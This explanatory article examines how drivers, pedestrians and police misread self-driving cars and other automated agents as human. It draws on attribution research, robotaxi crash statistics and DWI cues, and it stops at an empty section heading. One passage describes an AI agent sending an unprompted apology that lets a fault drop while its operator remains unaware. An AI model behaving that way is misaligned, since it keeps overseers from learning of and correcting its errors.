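# How bystanders misread automated agents as people

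## How do people read intent and condition from behavior?

An automated agent is a machine that chooses its own actions among people. Examples include self-driving cars, social media accounts run by software, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks, such as sending messages or submitting code, with little supervision. Much of what these machines do affects bystanders, who did not choose to use the machine and may not know that it is one. A bystander has to judge what the other party is about to do and whether it is fit to do it, often within a second or two and from as little as a pause, a swerve or an apology. People judge one another this way all their lives, and these judgments can be wrong when the other party is a machine.

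People can mistake a delay on a telephone line for a trait of the person they are talking to. In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) added hidden delays to telephone calls and asked callers to rate the connection and each other. Delays of up to 1.2 seconds did not lower ratings of the connection, but high delays made the other person seem less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious. In one of the two experiments, callers spoke to each stranger only once, so they had no earlier impression to rely on. *Awkward pauses in online calls make us see people differently*, a summary of the research for general readers in The Conversation, adds that callers also found a delayed partner less friendly.

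When an observer infers an intention, trait or condition from behavior, psychologists call the inference an attribution. Observers base attributions on cues and signals. A cue is a feature of behavior that informs an observer although nobody produced it for that purpose, as a late reply may suggest doubt. A signal, such as a turn indicator or a label, is produced to inform others. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, watched drivers and pedestrians at urban intersections and concluded that all movement conveys a driver's intention, but that drivers also use some movements as gestures, specifically to communicate. A driver who brakes early and hard to tell a pedestrian to go ahead is signaling, but this can look the same from the curb as braking because the road is wet, which is only a cue.

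### Why the cues work between people

A behavior is a useful sign of a person's state when that state causes it and few other things do. Drivers who are unsure whether to go take longer to start, and drunk drivers wander in their lane because alcohol impairs their steering corrections. People learn these connections from years of watching others, so they can use them without knowing the physiology. According to Schoenenberg and colleagues, a caller who hears a late reply might suppose that the other person is thinking, tired, briefly not listening, insecure or mentally slow. All of these explanations are about the person, and most silences in face-to-face conversation do have a cause of that kind.

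People can misread even each other. *Slow Lies*, a study of response speed, found that listeners take a delayed answer as a sign of insincerity, and it warns that an innocent suspect who answers slowly may look guilty. Observers can correct themselves if they know of another cause for the delay. PsyPost's *People who are slower to respond to questions* describes research in which observers judged people who paused before answering to be nervous and passive, and therefore introverted. They were less likely to judge a speaker this way after a four-second pause if the speaker was busy with another task. The telephone callers knew of no other cause. When a delayed line also carries an echo, however, callers hear their own voices come back, notice the delay and rate the connection lower.

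### What automation changes

A self-driving car can pause for reasons that no human driver has. Its planning software may keep a wide safety margin around anything that could move, and so stop well short of a crosswalk that nobody means to use. The car may also be waiting for an answer over a network. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a case from December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that such cars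 could lose contact with the people who support them remotely.

If a person were driving one of those cars, a longer wait would suggest to the driver behind that the person was more unsure, timid, or looking at a phone. That reading would be partly right here, because uncertainty in the software had started the pause. But the length of the wait also depended on how many other cars were requesting a check at the same moment, so a longer wait did not reliably indicate greater uncertainty. Waymo's account covers the delays and congestion but not how other drivers interpreted them.

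Behavior can also look normal when something is wrong. A person who is struggling with a task usually shows it by slowing down, stumbling over words or asking for help. A machine near the limit of what it can do may keep driving smoothly or writing fluently, in which case a bystander looking for signs of trouble won't see any.

### Attribution theory and the intentional stance

The psychologist Fritz Heider laid the foundations of attribution theory, partly through a short film. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students about two and a half minutes of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door in it, and asked them to write down what happened. One student described the film in geometric terms, while the other 33 described living beings, mostly people, who fought, hid and chased one another. The experimenters told another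 36 viewers to treat the shapes as persons and asked questions about them. Of these viewers, 35 described the large triangle with a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", including some who thought the smaller shapes had provoked it by teasing. The experimenters thought this was probably because it fought so relentlessly.

The viewers' interpretations depended on more than the movement. When the disc entered the rectangle during a fight, they saw it as hiding, and when the large triangle entered afterwards, they saw it as in pursuit. Heider and Simmel concluded that nobody can read a motive from a movement alone, and that the surroundings determine which motive people see. They give the example of two animals running in file through high grass. An observer sees a chase if a dog is running behind a rabbit, but sees one animal following the other if a small rabbit is running behind a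 big one. For bystanders at a crosswalk, the surroundings include the assumption that a person is driving. They rely on this assumption without noticing it, and until recently it was almost always true.

The film experiment is weak evidence that people project minds onto anything that moves, because the film was made to tell a story. Heider recalled in his autobiography that he had planned the large triangle as a bully and the other two shapes as lovers or friends (Malle and Ickes, 2000, *Fritz Heider*). The viewers were therefore understanding a story that someone meant to tell them, which makes the movements signals in the terms used above. A third group saw the film backwards, in an order that no one had composed. All but two of its 44 members still described human actions, but their instructions had asked for that, and their stories varied far more. The experiment is better evidence of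 how little movement it takes to convey a motive, even to people who know they are watching shapes. People who know they are facing a robot may attribute motives to it as well.

Malle and Ickes also argue that Heider's central distinction was between what a person does intentionally and what merely happens through or to that person, not between character and situation as explanations of behavior, as his theory is commonly summarized. Both distinctions matter to a bystander. When a driver cuts in, a bystander may wonder whether the driver meant to (intention) and whether the driver did it out of recklessness or because a child had run into the road (character or situation).

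Psychologists have found that people persistently tend to explain behavior by character. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define this bias as the tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behavior that the situation can entirely explain. They trace it to four mechanisms, of which the most relevant to automated agents is the observer's lack of awareness of the situation. Whether the tendency is really a bias is disputed, and Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) reopened the question in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*. But even an unbiased observer, who correctly weighs every circumstance they know of, will still go wrong if nobody is driving and they have no way of knowing it.

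Treating a machine as if it had intentions can be a useful way to predict its behavior, as the philosopher Dennett (1971) argues in *Intentional Systems*. Dennett uses a chess computer to describe three approaches to prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we predict the computer's moves from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we predict them from its program, assuming that it runs as designed. In the intentional stance, we work out the most rational move given the computer's goals and information, and expect it to make that move. Only the intentional stance is practical for someone playing against the computer, and it often works. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires, and the prediction is the same whether or not we use those words.

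By this standard, it is sensible for a pedestrian to think "that car wants to avoid hitting me". But an intentional prediction is only as good as its assumptions about goals and information, and the pedestrian takes both from human drivers. Dennett also observes that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other party did not see or hear something, or wanted something else, and question its overall rationality only as a last resort. People generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. When a car behaves oddly, this sequence runs from "he hasn't seen me" to "he's drunk". Each step is reasonable for a human driver, but an automated car can't be drunk, and it misses things and breaks down in different ways than a person does.

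### The inference as a probability

Hoorn and Tuinhof (2019), in *A Robot's Sense-making of Fallacies and Rhetorical Tropes*, put this kind of reasoning in logical form: whoever is in pain says "ouch"; the robot says "ouch"; therefore the robot is in pain. This is a deductive fallacy, because something else may have caused the "ouch", but the conclusion can still be a good guess if other causes are rare. How likely it is to be right depends on who is producing the behavior, and can be expressed as a probability.

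Write P(intent | behavior, human) for the probability that a certain intention lies behind a certain behavior when a human being is acting. This is what experience with people teaches. When the actor might be a machine and the observer cannot tell, the right quantity is an average over both possibilities:

P(intent | behavior) = P(intent | behavior, human) × P(human | behavior) + P(intent | behavior, automated) × P(automated | behavior)

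A machine's "intent" can simply mean what its planner is set to do next. Suppose, as an invented example, that when human drivers stop a little short of a crosswalk, they are offering to yield 80% of the time. For automated cars the figure is 30%, because most of their short stops come from safety margins and the car may move off at any moment. If automated cars make half of the short stops a pedestrian sees, the true share of offers is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. A pedestrian who assumes all the drivers are human acts on 80%, which is 25 percentage points too high.

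The overestimate of 25 percentage points is the automated share of the stops (0.5) multiplied by the difference between what the stop means in the two kinds of car (0.8 − 0.3). If either factor is zero, assuming that every driver is human causes no error. If automated cars yielded more reliably than people, pedestrians would underestimate instead and wait unnecessarily. The error depends on automated cars' share of the stops, which can be much larger than their share of the traffic. If they made up a tenth of the traffic but each stopped short nine times as often as other cars, they would account for half of the short stops.

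Knowing the correct average is less useful than knowing which cars are automated. Suppose a pedestrian steps out only when at least 70% sure of an offer, and encounters 100 short stops, 50 by human drivers and 50 by automated cars. A pedestrian who assumes all the drivers are human steps out every time, wrongly in 45 cases. One who knows the true average of 55% never steps out, and passes up 55 offers. One who could tell the cars apart would step out in front of the 50 human drivers, wrongly in 10 cases, and wait for the 50 automated cars, passing up 15 offers.

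Experience might correct some of this. A pedestrian who crosses the same street every day could drift from 80% toward 55% without learning why. But that takes clear feedback, and a pedestrian who guesses wrong at a crosswalk often gets none, because the car brakes again and they never learn that it was about to move. The mix of cars also changes from street to street and from year to year.

### Three errors

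The short stop is an example of misread intention, because the bystander expects one action when the agent is about to take another. People already make this error about each other. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how road users interact, cites evidence that wrongly assuming another driver will yield is a key contributor to fatal crashes at intersections. Automation adds a new source of such mistaken assumptions.

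A bystander can also misjudge the condition of an automated car's supposed driver, and conclude that the driver is drunk, ill or asleep. People who believe this will naturally call the police, keep well away or try to wake the driver. Officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a car and found nobody driving it, so they could not apply their procedure for an unfit driver. The bystander may still be right that something is wrong, since a car that weaves may well have a fault in a sensor or in its software.

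The remaining error concerns responsibility or authority. A bystander may predict the behavior correctly and still be wrong about who decided on it, who can change it and who will answer for it. Harel and Marron (2023) note in *The Human-or-Machine Matter* that seeing a person does not settle this, since someone may be reading out text that a machine composed or driving by a computer's instructions. Seeing a machine does not settle it either, because people may supervise a vehicle remotely and sometimes take control of it. On the road, this error can lead a pedestrian to glare at a passenger who has no say in where the car goes. The error can matter more online. An apology from a colleague usually means that somebody has recognized a fault and has some reason to avoid repeating it. If an AI agent wrote the apology unprompted, the recipient may accept it and let the matter drop while the agent's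 operator still doesn't know that anything went wrong.

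## What do road users take a self-driving car's movements to mean?

Drivers and pedestrians mostly settle who goes first by how they move. When a driver slows down and a pedestrian steps off the curb, they have agreed without speaking that the pedestrian will go first. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, studied these exchanges with Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen in video of traffic from five countries. Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) lists the five elements of movement they discussed: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. The table gives everyday examples.

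| Element | Making an offer or a request | Answering one |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | A driver eases off to open a space for a car in the next lane | The other driver moves into the space, or stays out until it closes |
| Speed | A driver slows early so that a pedestrian can cross | The pedestrian walks faster to take the offer, or hangs back to decline it |
| Position | A driver creeps into an intersection to claim the next turn | A driver on the cross street stays behind the line |
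| Indicating | A driver turns on a turn signal to ask for room | A driver who no longer wants the room switches the signal off |
| Stopping | A driver stops beside someone waiting at the curb | The person steps back and stands still so that the car can go first |

Timing matters as much as movement when drivers work out whether a gap is a signal or a cue. A gap that opens just after someone turns on a turn signal is probably an offer to let them in, but a gap that was there all along may only be a safe following distance. Self-driving software may not recognize a person's offer, or it may move the car in a way that people take for an offer when the car is about to do something else.

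Engineers can program some of these conventions one at a time. Waymo (2016) described one that applies on El Camino, a road with right-hand lanes wide enough for two lines of traffic. A car waiting in the middle of such a lane to turn right blocks the cars behind it, so human drivers keep to the right edge and let others pass on the left. Waymo had recently given its cars the ability to do the same. It is harder to program an exchange in which the correct move depends on what the other person has just done.

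### The family at the curb

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts filmed from the back seat while trying out self-driving cars. They studied individual sequences in depth and did not try to count events across the collection. They found that the cars had particular trouble giving way and driving on at the right moments.

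The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the curb of a residential street without a crosswalk in the United States. An approaching self-driving car slows, and the two adults wave it on. Instead, the car stops right next to them for 11 seconds. The family begins to cross, the car starts moving again, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

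When the car slowed, it appeared to be offering to let the family cross, and the adults declined by waving. A human driver would probably have driven on. The software did not act on the wave, and the car came to a full stop, which looked like a firmer offer. After 11 seconds the family accepted. But the car was not offering to wait, or at least it did not wait. Brown's explanation is that the car stops to avoid hitting pedestrians but then drives at them anyway because it does not understand their signals. The video can't show what the software was computing. The car may have stopped because people were standing close to the road, and set off again because they had stood still for long enough.

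In Brown's recordings, the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by halting on the road. Some of these situations were minor, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. Human drivers clear up such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance, but Brown points out that driverless cars lack these means.

We can't use the footage to estimate how often any of this happens, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload. It also shows only what people outside the car did, so we have to infer what they believed. That inference is fairly safe for the family, since people who step in front of a car and then jump back had presumably expected it to stay where it was.

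### Who misreads whom

*The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017), an earlier study, used public videos of Google's early self-driving test cars and of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver must still supervise. *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (Brown, 2017) describes a collection of 93 clips, 10.5 hours in all, from North America, Europe and Hong Kong. Most of them show Autopilot, and only nine, totaling 11 minutes, show Google's cars. The footage is about a decade old, so it doesn't show how well current systems drive. But three of the incidents show how a misreading develops, and they differ in who made the mistake.

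In one, a Tesla driver on a busy highway turned on the left turn signal to make room for a pickup truck merging from the right. The driver of a silver car coming up behind in the left lane stopped accelerating, which opened a space. Autopilot did not recognize this as an offer and kept the Tesla in its lane. The silver car's driver, apparently concluding that the Tesla driver had turned the offer down, sped up again. Autopilot then determined that the lane change was still safe and moved the Tesla across in front of the silver car. Brown writes that the other driver would understandably have found this doubly rude.

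The software made the first mistake by missing the offer. The Tesla driver had asked for the lane and never refused it, but the silver car's driver mistook the software's delay for a person's refusal, much as the telephone callers in the previous section mistook a delay on the line for inattention.

In a second incident, two Google cars were approaching an intersection, one some way behind the other, when a man in a red car crossed the four-lane highway and wedged himself between them to reach the left-turn lane. The second car's software did not misread him, and the car slowed down and let him in. Chris Urmson, the project's principal engineer, showed the clip at a conference in 2016 and asked, to laughter, what the man could have been thinking. Brown suggests that he may have taken the second car's safe following distance as an invitation. A Vice article about the research adds that human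 drivers generally don't leave such a gap in that situation, which would have made it look deliberate. But the clip also fits another explanation that Brown allows, that the man was simply forcing his way in, as people do in heavy traffic.

The third incident took place at a four-way stop, an intersection where all drivers must stop and then take turns. A Google car arrived just before a white car on the cross street. Drivers at these intersections creep forward to show that they are paying attention and about to go, but the Google car edged forward too little to convey urgency. The other driver misread this as hesitation and went first, so the Google car braked abruptly. The driver behind the Google car, who had no part in the exchange, had to stop quickly to avoid a collision.

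### Four-way stops and shuttle buses today

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States, and they still have trouble at four-way stops. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the cars drive up, stop, and take a very long time to start again. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Other drivers wonder whether the car is going.

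Human drivers at a four-way stop react to each other within a fraction of a second, so a self-driving car that has sat still for several seconds appears to have given up its turn. The other driver begins to move just as the car's software determines that it is safe to go. Both then brake, and the misunderstanding could repeat because each has to interpret the other's new hesitation.

Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who works with Brown, spent a long period riding on self-driving shuttle buses and filming them. She found that other road users are confused and frustrated when a bus suddenly halts in front of them, even where halting is the safest behavior from a technical perspective. She argues that this happens because human interaction has no "time-out mode". People nearby still interpret the stop, and may respond in ways that create a new problem, even if an engineer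 thinks of stopping as a way to leave the interaction until the situation is clearer.

Pelikan argues that a vehicle should be able to tell when people are making space for it, and then move quickly to use that space. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) analyzed video of a self-driving shuttle on trial as public transport and described how pedestrians stepped aside and stopped to let it pass. If the shuttle also stops, it appears to be offering to let the pedestrian go first.

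Reports of how other drivers interpret a halted self-driving car are rare. After the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when some of Waymo's driverless cars waited a long time at dark traffic lights, a resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. He said his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up and "seemed extremely frustrated". This account is second-hand and describes only one driver, who may have understood what the cars were doing and been frustrated because they were in the way.

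### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo is now deploying its cars in 15 US cities and adding more, and the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). For years San Franciscans knew them as the most polite cars in the city, which would wait at a stop sign for anyone who arrived at the same time. But Waymo has been trying to make them "confidently assertive", Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

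Residents told Bindley about other changes. One had followed two Waymos through a tunnel as they changed lanes together, and compared them to aggressive New York taxi drivers. Another had heard of a Waymo slowing at an intersection without quite stopping, though the company says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published counts of how often such behavior occurs.

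In one maneuver that Bindley reports, a Waymo at a four-way stop with several lanes set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. Vinkhuyzen and Melissa Cefkin, who studied road users for a self-driving car project, describe a similar move in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They call it "piggybacking", and say that they saw it fairly often at stop intersections and that their analysis of it contributed to the car's development. A self-driving car that seems to be jumping the line may therefore be following a human custom that the traffic rules leave out.

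More humanlike driving should reduce one source of error. If automated cars that stopped short of a crosswalk were yielding as often as human drivers who did the same, pedestrians could safely assume that every driver was human. But partial resemblance may be worse than either full resemblance or none. Brown warned in 2017 that cars that handle the mechanics of driving well but don't behave quite like human drivers could cause anger or frustration.

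A change in driving style also makes past experience less reliable. Marc Schreiber, a San Franciscan who told Bindley that he liked Waymos better when they followed traffic laws strictly, was in a crosswalk in front of one when it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. It caught him off guard, and he guessed that somebody had changed the programming to be more aggressive. Schreiber knew that the car was automated, but his expectations came from an earlier version of the software. A city's human drivers change their habits slowly, but a company can change how its whole fleet drives with a software update, and pedestrians get no notice.

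Yang, Chang and colleagues used a simulator to test whether drivers benefit when an automated car responds to them as a person would. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 50 licensed drivers from New York City wore virtual reality headsets and met an automated car at intersections with yield signs and no traffic lights. The experimenters timed the car to arrive at about the same moment as the participant. In some trials the car slowed to a crawl before the intersection, and in others it drove straight through. In the rest, a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers determined when the car should go, updating the timing as the participant moved.

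The responsive car caused less stress and hesitance than the cars that followed a fixed policy. This suggests that caution in the other car is not enough for a driver, since a car that always gives way also ignores what the driver is doing. The study is some of the better evidence on the subject because the researchers controlled the car's behavior, which nobody can do with YouTube footage. But the participants were young (27 on average) and in no danger, and the experiment measured how they experienced the encounters, which may not predict how often they would crash.

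### Does misreading cause collisions?

If people expect a self-driving car to keep going and it stops, some are likely to run into the back of it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined Waymo's reports to federal regulators on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. All of them involved driverless cars and were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

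That proportion is weak evidence by itself, because a car that rarely causes crashes will mostly appear in crashes that other people cause. The rate of such crashes per mile is more useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and their overall crash rate was 68% lower.

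Per mile, Waymo's cars had 32% as many crashes as human drivers and were hit from behind 60% as often. Their risk of being hit from behind was therefore lower, but these crashes made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' (0.60 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.9), which is why the proportion looks so alarming.

The comparison was difficult because companies had to report almost any contact to regulators, while human drivers often don't report even crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues judged from each incident's narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. Only 22% of the 736 incidents in their sample, which included other companies' cars, would or might have been reported. They then compared the Waymo cases with police records for human drivers, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless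 cars covered about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 alone, so the rates are based on a lot of driving. The judgments were subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each. The researchers also could not match the human miles by time of day.

The data also end before the reports of more assertive driving. According to newer Waymo figures reported by Understanding AI, which run to the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Those figures do not separate out rear-end crashes. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove at least 100 million miles during the seven months it examined. The 48 serious rear-end strikes would then amount to at most about one every two million miles, but there is no comparable count for human drivers.

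A low rate does not show that misreading is harmless. Waymo's cars might avoid other kinds of trouble so well that they still do better overall, even if their stops surprise people. For instance, a car that keeps well back from the vehicle in front seldom needs to brake hard, which also protects the driver behind. Measuring the harm from misreading alone would require comparing similar stops by human drivers and automated cars.

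The 48 crashes give a rough idea of how many could involve a misreading. In 24 of them, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a traffic light. A driver who hits a car waiting at a red light has usually failed to notice it or to brake in time, so what they expected it to do next hardly matters. A misreading is more likely at a stop sign, where the driver behind may expect the car to pull away and set off too early, but the count combines signs with lights. Another 13 Waymos were moving and six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and these 19 crashes are the most likely to involve a misreading. Four more happened after a Waymo had stopped for a passenger, and in the last a car drove at high speed into a line of stopped vehicles. In the one fatal crash, a Waymo was leaving the road for a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider landed in front of another car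 and later died. The rider may have expected the Waymo to stay on the road, or may not have been looking.

Collisions from other directions include some plausible cases of misreading. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who rode into its side. A Zoox robotaxi stopped in a crosswalk for an oncoming driver who was turning left, and a scooter rider swerved and hit its rear corner. Both riders had entered against the light, and both might have expected the car to clear the crosswalk. In another case, a Zoox vehicle waiting to turn left braked because a car in the opposite turn lane had "accelerated abruptly", and another vehicle hit it from behind. If the driver in the opposite lane did not intend to cut across, the software misread that driver.

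A self-driving car that stops in a bad place can also cause a crash without anyone misreading it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles joined the freeway and went around it. A fifth driver, who seems to have understood that the Waymo was not moving, tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

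### What the crash records leave out

Crash reports contain little about what the other driver believed. The company operating the automated car writes the report from its own sensor data and describes where the vehicles were and how they made contact. According to Government Technology, after a Zoox robotaxi's collision at a San Francisco intersection, Zoox gave state officials a clinical description of the crash and supplied video to regulators, but declined to release the footage publicly, as it was entitled to do. Tesla redacts the entire narrative from its federal reports.

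Sorting crashes into types removes still more detail. When a car brakes for a pedestrian and the vehicle behind runs into it, Teoh and colleagues do not code the crash as involving a pedestrian, because the pedestrian was not hit. This rule is sensible for comparing crash rates and matches their treatment of the police data. But it puts a crash in which the pedestrian, the car and the driver behind failed to coordinate in the same category as one in which the driver behind was looking at a phone. Asking that driver afterwards would help only a little, since someone who has just hit a stationary car has a reason to say that it stopped without warning. The reports also do not establish whether the driver knew that the car was automated.

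Without that information, several other explanations fit the same crashes. One is exposure, since a vehicle that spends its days on city streets, waiting at lights and stopping for passengers, gives others many chances to hit it. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a San Francisco crash to which the Waymo's behavior contributed nothing. The Waymo was empty and waiting at a red light when a Tesla traveling at 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars, killing a person in one of them and pushing that car into the Waymo. The collision later made up a third of the statistical case in a report that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers.

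Sometimes the driver behind can't see why the car has stopped. Waymo (2016) described crosswalks without stoplights where other vehicles can hide a pedestrian, so drivers have to brake when the car in front suddenly stops for someone they may not have seen. A human driver who stopped there would face the same risk of being hit from behind.

Harder braking is the explanation most difficult to separate from misreading. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In a separate crash, the self-driving car had stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. A car that brakes unusually hard leaves the driver behind less time to react, whatever that driver believes. But drivers also choose their following distance partly by predicting what the car ahead will do, and on a clear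 road they predict that it will keep going. Video and braking data from the companies' cars could help separate the two explanations by showing how sharply the car slowed and whether the driver behind was already too close or had begun to accelerate.

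## When is an automated agent taken for an impaired person?

Just after midnight on Saturday, September 27, 2025, two police officers were patrolling for drunk drivers in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. According to Bindley, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were talking about how Waymos were beginning to drive more like humans when one on the other side of the intersection made a U-turn. The officers saw a no-U-turn sign and switched on their lights, and the car pulled over. Levenson and Rosenhall report in The New York Times that the car had turned from a left-turn-only lane, and that Smithmatungol's partner looked inside and said, "Oh, no one's in it."

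Waymo had trained the officers, and they used the car's two-way link to reach a representative, who apologized and said the company would look into it. They could not write a ticket. Smithmatungol told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that police could leave a parking ticket with an empty car but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The officers drove off and left the car there.

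Some news outlets presented this as a case of police mistaking a robot for a drunk. Landymore's headline, *Police Pull Over Waymo to Check for Drunk Driving*, gives suspected drunk driving as the reason for the stop. KTVU's *Police stumped when Waymo makes illegal U-turn in San Bruno* gave the car a motive, saying it turned "presumably to avoid the DUI checkpoint" (DUI is driving under the influence). A Waymo, unlike a drunk driver, has no reason to avoid the police. There was also no checkpoint, since the San Mateo Daily Journal describes the operation as a patrol, which led to one stop of a driver who was under the influence. KTVU's writer knew that nobody was driving and may have been joking.

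The officers say in their accounts that they stopped the car for the illegal turn. They were looking for drunk drivers, so they may well have wondered whether this driver was drunk, but neither says so in these reports. It is also unclear whether they recognized the car as a Waymo before stopping it. The partner's remark sounds surprised, but someone who recognized a Waymo could still have expected to find a passenger.

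### How police spot a drunk driver

If the officers did suspect drunk driving, they had good grounds. *The Visual Detection of DWI Motorists* (2010), a police guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, includes illegal turns among its 24 cues for driving while intoxicated (DWI). Researchers interviewed officers across the country and listed more than 100 driving behaviors that predicted a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08%. They then cut the list to 24 in three field studies involving hundreds of officers and more than 12,000 stops.

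The guide sorts the cues into four groups and gives a range of probabilities for each. The last column of the table adds possible causes in an automated car.

| Type of problem | Examples of cues | Probability that a human driver is drunk | Possible cause in an automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane position | Weaving, drifting, straddling a lane line | 50–75% | A sensor or software fault |
| Speed and braking | Stopping too short, driving at least 10 mph under the limit | 45–70% | A wide safety margin |
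| Vigilance | Stopping in a lane for no apparent reason, responding slowly to a traffic signal | 55–65% | A wait for a remote confirmation check |
| Judgment | Illegal turns, unsafe lane changes, following too closely | 35–90% | An error in planning the route |

Random traffic stops at night find a drunk driver only about 3% of the time, so even the weakest cue, which raises the probability to 35%, is informative. The odds rise from about 1:32 to about 1:2, which would mean that drunk drivers show the cue roughly 17 times as often as sober ones. This estimate is rough because officers in the field studies chose which cars to stop and may have noticed other things about them.

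The guide also explains that alcohol makes it harder to hold a lane, brake smoothly and notice a change in the traffic signal, and makes drivers less inhibited about illegal turns. Because alcohol can cause all of these cues, a second cue makes it more likely that the driver is impaired. The probability is at least 50% with any two cues, and at least 65% with weaving plus any other cue.

### Why the cues fail for automated cars

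Automated cars can show the same cues, but alcohol is never the cause. In November 2015, an officer in Mountain View, California, noticed traffic building up behind a car doing 24 mph in a 35-mph zone, slow enough to count as a cue in the guide. The Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015) reports that the officer pulled alongside and realized it was one of Google's self-driving cars. A person on board took over and pulled over. The officer then asked how the car chose its speeds.

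Driving in opposing lanes is another cue. The Independent's *Nobody's home* reports that in June 2024 a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into oncoming lanes in a construction area. A passerby came over and said he had thought there might be a passenger. According to police dispatch records quoted by CarExpert, the car "freaked out" and ran a red light when the officer turned on his lights and siren. That phrase attributes panic to the car, or at least uses the language of panic, but it doesn't suggest drunkenness. None of the reports in The Independent, CarExpert or the Los Angeles Times mentions a suspicion that anyone was impaired.

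A human driver who went the wrong way and then ran a red light in front of a police car would be strongly suspected of drunk driving, because two such mistakes are unlikely to be a coincidence and alcohol would explain both. In an automated car, a single software fault could cause several such mistakes. The second mistake may then confirm that the car has a serious problem, but it doesn't suggest that alcohol is involved.

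The effect on the guide's figures depends on how many of the vehicles showing a cue are automated. Suppose, as an invented example, that 35% of human drivers showing a cue are impaired, and that one in five vehicles showing it is automated. Of 100 such vehicles, 80 have human drivers, 28 of whom are impaired. The other 20 have no driver who could be impaired, so the probability of impairment falls from 35% to 28%.

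The cue would still be worth acting on, since 28% is more than nine times the rate in random night stops. Even if half of the vehicles showing the cue were automated, the figure would be 17.5%. It would fall to about the random rate only if nine in ten were automated.

Some cues will lose more value than others. According to the guide, when police find a vehicle stopped in a lane for no apparent reason, the driver is drunk more than half the time and may even be asleep. But in Brown's recordings, stopping in the road was also self-driving cars' most common response to something unusual. In a city with many robotaxis, an officer should therefore trust that cue less than weaving, unless the robotaxis also weave. Nobody has published the counts needed to correct the guide's figures for each cue.

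Knowing which cars are automated would help more, and a lamp on the car could show this from a distance. Without one, the officer finds out after the stop, when police normally look for stronger evidence, such as slurred speech, an odor of alcohol or fumbling with a license. The guide gives these signs a probability of at least 85%, but they all require a driver.

Stopping the car is reasonable whether the officer suspects drink or a software fault, because either can make it dangerous, but the next step should differ. Police can end the immediate danger from a drunk driver by taking the driver off the road. A software fault may affect other cars running the same software, so the company has to know about it. The San Bruno officers reported the turn and left the car there, which they would hardly have done with a driver they believed was drunk.

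### When automation hides an impaired driver

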